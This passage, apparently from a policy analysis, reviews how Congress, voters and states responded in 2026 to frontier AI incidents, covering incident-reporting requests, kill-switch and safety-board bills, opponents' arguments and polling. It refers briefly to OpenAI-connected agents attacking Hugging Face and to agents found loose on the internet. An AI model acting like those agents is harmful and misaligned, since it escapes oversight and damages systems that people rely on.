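On 29 October the Democratic leaders of the House committees responsible for AI wrote to five frontier AI companies, asking them to report safety incidents and cases of misalignment to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Democrats were in the minority, and the companies faced no penalty for ignoring the request.

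The effect of such a request would depend on what a company counts as an incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a report within 48 hours could have reached Congress a day after the public announcement. The German wiki incident is a stronger argument for the request. If OpenAI discovered those agents on 22 June, as the researchers who found the edits suspect, Congress would have heard by 24 June, 72 days before Reuters published the story. The most valuable report would have been about the agents that a team at OpenAI saw on the internet in late May. It could have reached Congress more than six weeks before the attack, but only if the team had recognised what it saw.

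The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on 19 November, could give such reports an audience (Whitesides, 2026, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers. Lau and colleagues add that members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened.

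A caucus could be useful. After the Hugging Face incident, legislators sent separate letters, and a group that already knew whom to call could have asked better questions sooner. But a caucus is an informal group of legislators and can't issue subpoenas. It can respond rapidly only if a company tells it about an incident or the news is already public.

The table separates attention (legislators say something matters), inquiry (they try to find out more) and lawmaking. None of the proposals in it became law in this period.

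| Date in 2026 | Step in Congress | Kind | Result by 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Lawmaking | Still in committee in late November |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | No power to compel answers |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to act | Attention | The House leaves early for its recess |
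| 16 September | Kennedy tries to pass a kill-switch bill | Lawmaking | Paul objects; no vote |
| 29 September | Warner tries to pass a bill creating a safety board | Lawmaking | Cruz objects; no vote |
| 30 September | METR testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Inquiry | No agreement on next steps |
| 29 October | House Democrats ask five companies for reports within 48 hours | Inquiry | Voluntary |
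| 19 November | House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Attention | 26 founding members |

### Why opponents said no

Johnson's main reason was competition with China. He told CNN on 13 September that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. Trump made a similar argument after meeting technology executives on 29 September. He described a contest with one winner and no "second place", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

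The best case for this view is that American rules bind only companies within American reach. If the rules slow those companies down while Chinese companies carry on, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to the kind of long pause that Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed, unless China agrees to pause too.

That objection is much weaker when applied to incident reporting, which hardly slows a company at all. Warner's bill would also have required developers to give the safety board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. If this delayed every release by the full 45 days and the United States had a one-year lead, the delay would use up about an eighth of that lead. A company could probably keep using the model internally in the meantime.

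Some members of Congress thought rivalry with China was a reason for more cooperation on safety. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump on 24 September, as he met President Xi Jinping, to urge closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. It argued that the United States could do this while protecting its security and technological lead. The two governments agreed that week to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do much, because the United States was ahead.

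Cruz also objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, though he said he shared the concerns about safety. He said he would prefer a role for independent judges. His worry about authority is reasonable, and Anthropic's own draft bill gives a judge such a role. Cruz also wanted a federal law to deal with the differences between state laws, and did not want to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

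Paul made a similar complaint about Kennedy's bill. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul was right that a loosely worded mandate could apply too broadly. But if the committee had taken a year to report, the models it studied would have been out of date by the time it finished.

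In an interview quoted by the conservative site RedState, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, accused the Democrats of politicising AI and holding up a bill that the Commerce Committee had approved in 2024. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) adds that he saw no urgency. The stalled talks between Cruz and Klobuchar give some support to the claim that both parties were needed and had not agreed, but it was Republicans who objected to the two September bills.

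Trump went furthest in dismissing the warnings, calling fears about AI a "hoax" and saying that companies could regulate themselves while the Justice Department and the FBI dealt with wrongdoing. Those agencies can punish crimes afterwards but are poorly placed to give early warning.

Apart from Trump, few of these opponents denied that the incidents were real or important. Cruz, Johnson and Thune knew about the same attack as Warner and Trahan. The two sides disagreed about what rules would cost, who should enforce them and whether there was time to wait. A more detailed report from OpenAI might have changed a few points in that argument but probably wouldn't have settled it.

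### What voters were worried about

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues attribute a matching result to NBC and interpret it as close to a mandate to deal with AI. Neither summary gives the sample size or the full wording of the question.

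The 56% figure can't measure fear of frontier models, because the question also covered data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to AI. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centres on local electricity prices or water supplies. About six in ten supported limiting the number of new data centres, so these concerns alone could account for the whole 56%.

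The answers also don't show what position voters took on AI. A voter who wanted a data centre for the jobs, or who feared losing to China, could also have called AI a major factor. Voters who named AI may also have named several other major factors. The share for whom rogue or superintelligent AI was a major factor could be from almost zero to 56%.

Voters and politicians seem to have cared a great deal about data centres, and politicians had good reason to think that more votes depended on electricity bills than on sandboxes. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The House passed a bill on their energy costs by 417 votes to 3 in a month when it took no vote on the safety bills. Senate Democrats blocked the energy bill on 30 September because it only required state regulators to consider new standards, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed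 data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill with protections for electricity customers. The Republicans' own campaign organisation had warned that data centres were the "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, a senator in a close race in Ohio.

In another poll, in October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to The Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), which doesn't name the pollster or give the question. Some of those voters may mainly want rules about jobs, children or fake images.

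It is also a single reading, so it can't show that the summer changed anyone's mind. To show that, a pollster would need to have asked similar groups the same question before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and again in the autumn. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. Neither the October figure nor the exit poll has a comparable reading from before the announcement, so neither measures how the incidents affected public opinion.

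### Do warnings change people's minds?

An experiment could show better than a poll whether warnings change which policies people support. Researchers would show a random half of their participants a warning about frontier AI and the other half an unrelated text, then ask everyone which policies they support. If the groups were large enough, any substantial difference in their answers would be due to the warning.

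No adequate experiment appears to have tested whether such a warning changes support for a particular policy and whether the change lasts. Researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 66% to 71%. They would also have to question the same people again some weeks later, because readers of an alarming text may feel differently after a few days of other news.

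Even a good experiment on the public wouldn't reveal much about legislators, who also hear from lobbyists and party leaders. ControlAI's meetings are closer to the real situation, but they have no control group, so their effect can't be isolated. The only other evidence on persuasion comes from polls, which measure something broader than the risk in question.

### Did informed outsiders act?

Legislators and the public acted, but mostly in ways that required little of them. The Hugging Face attack clearly influenced what some legislators did. The House letter of 15 September and the caucus's launch announcement both cited it, and the letter used details that OpenAI had disclosed. But Solender notes that the alarm in September also revived existing bipartisan proposals, which is easier than writing new ones.

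The clearest examples of law in 2026 came from the states. The governors of New York and Illinois had signed their laws before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the laws were not responses to the summer's incidents.

It is too early to conclude that Congress won't act. Only 133 days passed between OpenAI's admission and 1 December, and the House was away for much of that time. Even SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature, and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. If Congress took as long to respond to the Hugging Face attack as it did to pass the Oil Pollution Act, it would act by December 2027.

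The new Congress will find it easier to question AI companies than to pass laws. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can subpoena the companies that were free to ignore their letters in August. They hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, assuming every Democrat voted to override. The Legal 500 expects hearings and document requests in early 2027 but thinks comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident.

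The record of 2026 therefore supports only a weak form of the premise that informed outsiders act. Some legislators who knew what had happened asked for more information and proposed rules, while others who knew the same facts blocked the proposals. Disclosure seems to have been necessary for most of the activity in Congress, but it was not enough to produce a law.

The year also offers little evidence about whether legislators act on early warnings, because Congress reacted mainly to attacks and breaches that had already happened, and to what employees and executives said about them. METR's report of 5 November, by contrast, described a dangerous trend before it had any known victims. Two weeks later Trahan published an outline of her rewritten FRONTIER Act. If METR's finding prompted her planned rules on recursive self-improvement, they would be the year's best example of a legislator acting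 on an early warning. The timing is consistent with that, but Trahan may already have been planning the rules.
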